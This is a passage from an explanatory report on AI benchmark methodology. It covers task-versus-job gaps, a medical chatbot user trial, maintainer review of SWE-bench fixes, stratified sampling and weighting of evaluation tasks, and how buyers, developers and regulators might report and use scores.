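Difficulty may not be a single number either. The Center for AI Safety found no drop in success on the Remote Labor Index as projects took people longer. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled musician, but current models still fail at it, while they can finish in minutes coding or digital art that takes a person hours. Ho and colleagues, however, found that their ability scores closely matched a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success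 rate. Their formula accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizon.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon measure. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Why a task is not a job

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean models could replace workers. All three benchmarks give an agent one fixed request and grade the result. A real client might change the brief after seeing a draft, or not know what they want until someone asks.

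For most of these tasks, someone has also already done the hard part of the preparation. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the prompt and its files contain only what the agent needs, apart from anything it must find on the web. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished work, which makes it closer to using an office computer. None of the three includes a company's habits and strategy, or the other work that competes for an employee's time. These omissions matter less for freelance projects, because freelancers often know little about their clients' businesses.

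Brand and Burnham also think the scores available in February may have been too low. The early Remote Labor Index runs had a one-hour limit and little of the software the projects needed. APEX-Agents gave models 79 tools to manage, many of which only wrapped programs the models could have used directly. Better software for the agents could therefore raise scores without bringing a model any closer to handling a whole job.

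Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spent their time, which gives a rough idea of how much of a job these tests leave out. Core activities took up 47%, and the rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. If AI did all the core work instantly and nothing else changed, these people could do about 1.9 times as much (1 ÷ 0.53). Checking the AI's output would reduce that gain. AI could also help with email and administration, but the benchmark mostly tests the core work.

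Brand and Burnham expect this kind of change to resemble what has happened in programming, with workers spending less time carrying out tasks and more on planning, delegating and checking. On that view, a saturated benchmark would be good evidence that a model is a capable assistant for certain tasks, but weak evidence about how many people an employer needs.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on more of the work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average, which doesn't mean that 65% of their work was ready to use.

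Epoch's staff also publish a continuously updated version of the single-number scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on it. The same newsletter said that AI could not yet automate Epoch's jobs. Hong found that the two models that later led the index also fell short of the employee standard. Readers could use the index to identify strong models, but not to tell whether any was good enough to do these jobs. The October test had only 11 tasks, all from one research organization, so the result may not hold for other employers.

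### What happened when people used the models

Two studies compared test results directly with what people got from the models. Both found large gaps, though for different reasons.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots help members of the public make medical decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

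| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left important details out of their messages, and some didn't act on a correct suggestion from the model.

The researchers also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations failed to predict how badly people would do. This is a problem for Saxon and colleagues' proposal to test customer service chatbots with simulated customers, because a simulated customer may explain a problem more clearly than a real one.

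The participants were acting out written scenarios, and people who are actually ill might ask more questions or take more care. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out. The trial therefore doesn't establish how useful today's chatbots are to patients. It does show that a model capable of answering correctly in nearly every case can still fail to help its users find the answer.

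In METR's study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), four maintainers from three projects used in SWE-bench reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. A fix passes SWE-bench if it passes the project's automatic tests, but a maintainer also cares whether the code is readable and whether it will cause trouble elsewhere.

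The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree or change their minds, so the researchers adjusted for this. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. Their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average.

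The agents had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would, and some of the rejected fixes might have needed only small changes. Still, the benchmark score greatly overstated the share of bugs an agent could fix unaided. Only four people reviewed the fixes, so the size of the gap may differ for newer agents and other projects.

A better grader could have caught most of the problem in the software study, because maintainers were judging the same fixes that had passed the tests. In the medical study, the models already gave good answers when they had the full description, and the problem appeared only when people used them, so a better answer key would not have revealed it.

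### Whether benchmark gains carry over

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, February 2025) argues that rising benchmark scores are weak evidence of what models can do in general, because developers aim for high scores and test questions leak into training data. Fodor cites a test on which GPT-4 answered 65% of publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. He also cites research in which tuning models on some benchmarks lowered their scores on others, the opposite of what we would expect if the benchmarks measured a single shared ability.

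Fodor's other main argument is that builders seldom check whether their benchmarks predict performance on practical tasks. A person who can solve research mathematics can probably also learn to process invoices, but computers have long been good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy. A chess program, for example, doesn't need the general intelligence that a human grandmaster has.

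GPT-6 Astra has settled two of the open Erdős conjectures in a benchmark that Epoch released after FrontierMath. A computer checks every step of each proof, so a shortcut to a number would have failed. This answers Fodor's doubt that even FrontierMath showed real mathematical ability, since a model could reach its numerical answers through superficial shortcuts. In mathematics, rising scores on a hard test were an early sign of an ability that mattered outside the test.

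Scores on professional work have risen too. The best result on the first version of Agents' Last Exam rose from 24.0% in June 2026 to 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. The rise on APEX-Agents looks larger, but the benchmark changed between the two scores. Its builders had also published all 480 original tasks with their checklists and reference answers, so developers could have trained on them. The Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence against Fodor because only 10 of its 240 projects are public, and human graders compare the results with work that somebody paid for.

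These gains are good evidence that progress on benchmarks is related to practical work, but they don't show that getting better at hard mathematics made models better at freelance design. More computing power and better training could have improved both, much as model size may have raised scores across Kearns's 19 tasks.

Fodor makes a stronger case in asking for evidence that a score predicts performance in a particular use. The medical trial found no benefit to users from models that almost always recognized the condition on their own, and the maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed its tests. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot will help its patients has to test it with patients, even if it has passed the hardest medical exam available.

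## Combining the two: weights, separate scores and separate tests

Benchmark builders can include a rare type of task more often than users ask for it, then correct for this by giving each of those tasks less weight in the average. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra members of a small minority and count each of them for less. This is called stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups, called strata, and sampling each group separately.

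### A thousand tasks, divided three ways

Model B from the opening example succeeds at 92% of common requests, 80% of occasional ones and 60% of rare ones, and the three types make up 80%, 18% and 2% of use. If builders draw 1,000 tasks in proportion to use, about 20 will be of the rare type. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured success rate and the true one, is

standard error for one type = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

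where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. For 20 rare tasks this gives √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) = 0.11, or 11 points, so the test could easily put B's rate at 45% or 75%. With 333 tasks of each type, the error on the rare type falls to 2.7 points.

The builders can still recover the everyday average by multiplying each type's score by its usage weight, w, and adding up the results. The error of that average is

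standard error of the average = √(sum over types of w² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Common, occasional and rare tasks | Error on common | Error on occasional | Error on rare | Error of everyday average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800, 180, 20 (by use) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 0.96 |
| 333, 333, 333 (equal groups) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.25 |
| 600, 250, 150 (a compromise) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Equal groups cut the error on the rare type by three quarters and raise the error of the average by less than a third. The compromise in the last row barely raises the error of the average. Much of the disagreement over whether to sample common or rare requests is therefore about a few hundredths of a point.

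Larger groups of tasks matter most when models are close. Suppose a third model succeeds at 70% of rare tasks, 10 points more than B. With 20 rare tasks per model, the standard error of the difference is 15 points, so the test can't show which model is better at them. With 333 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.7 points, which is small enough to make the 10-point gap clear.

Without the correction, B's average over equal groups is 77.3 instead of 89.2, and anyone who took the lower figure for everyday performance would be badly misled. Separate groups also let other people apply their own weights without running a new test. If a laboratory's requests were 72% common, 18% occasional and 10% rare, model B would score 86.6 and model A 83.8, the reverse of their order under general use.

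Fogliato, Patil and colleagues describe the options in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024). Neyman allocation gives the most precise average by making the number of tasks of each type proportional to w × √(p × (1 − p)). For model B that means 726 common tasks, 241 occasional and 33 rare. The error of the average falls only from 0.96 to 0.95 points, and the error for the rare type is still 8.5 points.

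In experiments with image classifiers, Fogliato and colleagues found that stratifying could make an estimate ten times as efficient on some datasets and no better on others. Stratifying worked best when they grouped images by how likely the model was to get them right. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than a simple random sample, because it depends on success rates that testers have to guess beforehand. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, deals with this by first running 5% of each group as a pilot.

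These errors also assume that the tasks are independent. Ten questions about the same document are not independent, because a model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such clusters could make the standard error more than three times as large. If the standard error tripled, 333 tasks would give no more information than 37 independent ones.

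### What reweighting cannot fix

Rare requests are a harder problem when they are much rarer than 2%. If one request in 100,000 is of a certain type, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

If one request in 100,000 is of a particular kind, benchmark builders would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding one example, and about 33 million to expect 333. Yet a service that handles 10 million requests a day (an invented figure) would receive about 100 such requests daily. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 prompts doesn't rule out that they are more common. By a standard rule, when something doesn't occur in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, which for 1,000 prompts is one request in 333.

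Builders can search the logs for such requests or write their own. But if they collect 333 tasks of this type and weight the type by its share of usage, a model that improves from 0% to 100% on them gains a thousandth of a point on the average. If the type has no users yet, its weight is zero, so a model that had just learned to break an encryption standard would score the same as before.

Benchmark builders can give a type of task more weight because a failure would be dangerous or because they expect demand to grow. They may disagree about how much weight to add because their values and forecasts differ, and a sampling formula can't resolve that disagreement.

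*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that partly avoids the need for very large tests. For each query, it estimates the probability that the model will respond with some unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the method can extrapolate from a small test to as many as a thousand times more queries. This helps predict rare responses to the kinds of query already in the test, but presumably helps much less with kinds that are missing from it.

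Cost is the other limit. Suppose a tester has $10,000, an ordinary task costs $2 to run and grade, and a long professional project costs $200. The tester can afford 5,000 ordinary tasks, or 2,500 ordinary tasks and 25 projects if the budget is split evenly. Splitting it raises the error on model B's everyday average only from 0.4 to 0.6 points. But if the model completes half of the projects, the error on its completion rate is 10 points. Halving that error would take 100 projects, which would cost twice the budget.

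The usual formula for dividing a budget among task types makes long projects even scarcer. It divides each type's Neyman share by the square root of the cost per task, so a type that costs 100 times as much per task gets a tenth as many tasks. A type with no usage weight gets no tasks. Anyone who wants to test expensive abilities that few people use therefore has to set money aside for them.

### Two designs that combine the aims

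Forum AI, a company that builds tests with panels of experts, tries to serve both aims with one set of prompts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the aims as "in genuine tension". The prompts should be as messy and unclear as real ones, because polished questions miss important failures. But they must also probe known weaknesses and include enough high-risk cases to give meaningful results.

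Their prompts come from three sources. Some are real questions, lightly edited, from places such as forums and social media. Experts write others about situations that real questions rarely cover. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and supply matched pairs, such as the same political question asked from the left and from the right. The company aims to keep 65% of the set the same from one round to the next so that scores stay comparable, and updates the rest as events change. It keeps all the prompts private.

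In its first application, which covers questions about the news, Forum AI sorts prompts by nine subject areas, four types of request and five levels of complexity. That makes 180 combinations, so ten prompts for each would require 1,800. Many combinations must be rare among real users, which is why synthetic prompts are useful. The average score on a set like this can reflect everyday use only if the builders know how common each combination is. Otherwise it depends on how many prompts they wrote for each one.

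The company's own checks show why rare cases need extra examples. Two experts independently labelled the sources that models had cited. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.83 for the type of source (95% interval 0.76 to 0.89) and 0.69 for whether a government controlled the outlet (0.52 to 0.83). Goldfarb and colleagues explain that few outlets in the test set were state-controlled. They oversample rare categories for these checks, but about 150 sources were evidently too few to measure agreement on government control precisely.

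*Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, instead requires each task to be both typical of a profession and hard for leading models. Experts in fields such as finance, law and education submitted problems from their own work, and reviewers rejected unusual cases as well as easy ones. This avoids the objection that hard tests consist of puzzles nobody needs solved. However, tasks count as typical because experts judge them so, not because they appear often in a usage log or survey.

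The condition excludes easy tasks, as the difficulty filters used on chat logs do, so the benchmark's score can't represent average performance in everyday use. Reweighting by profession wouldn't help, because the easy tasks are missing from every profession. Builders could fix this by keeping a small random sample of the easy tasks they reject.

The benchmark has 1,346 tasks, but the published results use only 245 because grading is expensive. Experts have to mark one model's answers in detail to guide the automatic judge. The paper omits separate scores for computer science and healthcare because their samples were too small. If the 245 tasks kept the proportions of the full set, about 14 would have been in healthcare. Using 35 tasks from each of the seven fields would have made their scores equally precise.

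Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.2% overall and GPT-5.4 64.8%, a gap too small to matter much. But GPT-5.4 led by 11.4 points in finance, while Claude led by 6.7 in engineering and applied science. A firm doing only these two kinds of work would do better with GPT-5.4 if finance made up more than about 37% of the total. Newer models have replaced both, but the same calculation works for any two models.

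### How much the choice of weights matters

An early study of the effect of weights, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024), gave the questions in four benchmarks 100,000 different sets of random weights. On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places under about half of the sets of weights. On a test of summarizing news stories, models almost never changed places.

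These results are weaker evidence about users' needs than they seem, because giving each question its own random weight is also a standard way to estimate sampling error, known as the Bayesian bootstrap. With 1,200 questions and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 draws would be about 6 points above or below the average, which is similar to the reported spread. Two models with nearly equal scores would also change places in about half of the draws, so the ANLI result probably means the top two were tied.

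Ailem and colleagues also grouped questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Changing the weights within those groups moved some models by as many as five places. This is better evidence that the mix of questions matters, although these weights didn't represent any real group of users either.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, changed the weights of whole benchmarks instead. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. The model with the highest average was 441st on the mathematics benchmark. In 10,000 random weightings of the six benchmarks, a different model came first 38% of the time, and 23 models came first at least once. With weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials.

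Many of those models were variants of one another, so a change at the top may often have replaced one good model with a very similar one. A rank of 441st out of 4,576 is also still in the top tenth. People could have trusted the ranking to find a reasonably good model, but not the best one for mathematics.

In other cases the weights hardly matter. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, averages nine measures. It also tests several other ways of combining them, and the same three models rank highest each time.

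Some scoring rules also create large weights that nobody chose. A benchmark called SWE-fficiency measures how much agents speed up software, and combines its 498 tasks with a harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores. Each task's share of the total is

weight of a task = (1 ÷ its score) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ score over all tasks)

so a task with a score near zero has an enormous weight. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that one failed task carried 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's result. With equal weights it would have carried 0.2%. Penalizing a disastrous slowdown is reasonable, but readers of the ranking would probably assume that it reflected all 498 tasks.

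### Four ways to report the results

| Report | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One blended score | Following progress, or making a first shortlist | Strengths and weaknesses cancel out |
| A score for each task type | Choosing a model for a known mix of work | Each score rests on fewer tasks |
| The average beside the best case | Comparing what users get with what a model can do | The best case depends on the tester's budget and skill |
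| Separate tests | Making one decision with its own standard | Results aren't comparable across tests |

A blended score works well when its parts agree. Sha and Zhao prove a limit for two benchmarks whose scores have a correlation of ρ. The best that any weighted average can do for both at once is a correlation with each of

√((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a correlation of 0.96, so an average of the two could have a correlation of up to 0.99 with each. In a group of 188 well-known models, a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories had a correlation of −0.64, which lowers that limit to 0.42. An average of those two would be a poor measure of either ability. Across all 4,576 models, their correlation was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. Like a score on a hard test, a blended score is more useful for comparing very different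 models than similar ones.

Buyers need a score for each type of task, with the price beside it. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) studied how computer scientists use leaderboards. Seven of its eight participants asked for cost information, the most requested feature. Participants also wanted results for their own fields.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets people choose and weight the kinds of prompt they care about. The tool uses about 136,000 votes from LMArena. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 contests and lost 30. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data.

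Narrow categories contain too few votes to measure small differences between models reliably. Jung and colleagues divided the votes into 53 categories, which leaves an average of about 97 contests per model in each, or about 70 without ties. If a model won half of those 70, its win rate would have a standard error of 6 points. The mathematics result is too large to be luck, but voters also reward style. When only one of two mathematical answers was correct, they chose it 74% of the time.

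A buyer with a shortlist should then test the models on its own work. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a program that may help organizations that can't publish their material. Outside experts supply test data that developers never see, and NIST runs leading models on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the data providers will get comparative results. The newsrooms that wouldn't release documents for a public benchmark might accept this arrangement, though they would have to trust NIST with them.

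**Developers** need the same scores by type, measured repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks. If an update cut model B's success on rare tasks from 60% to 30%, its everyday average would fall by only 0.6 points, less than one standard error on a 1,000-task test. A developer who watched only the average would miss the drop on rare tasks. Setting a minimum score for each type can catch such losses.

Comparing a model's average score with its best score over repeated attempts helps a developer decide what to fix. A model whose score rises with repeated attempts has the ability but uses it unreliably, while one whose score doesn't rise lacks the ability. *NIST benchmark reliability*, which Princeton researchers wrote as a comment on a draft NIST guide after testing 14 models, argues that accuracy alone is insufficient and that evaluators should treat reliability as a goal in its own right.

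**Regulators** usually have to decide whether a particular risk is acceptable, so they need separate tests. If dangerous abilities had a 2% weight in a blended score, a 50-point jump in a model's score for weapon design would move the total by only one point, and it would be unclear whether that point should count for or against the model. According to NIST (2026), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs automated tests of general abilities such as mathematics and software engineering, and separately assesses risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology with other US government agencies.

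For dangerous abilities, the regulator should look at the model's best performance, since one success may be enough to cause harm. For a product that gives medical advice, it instead needs to know how often ordinary patients get a wrong answer. That test should sample real patients' questions, with extra cases from small groups such as children, and report dangerous errors separately. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so an average of the two results would be useless to the regulator.
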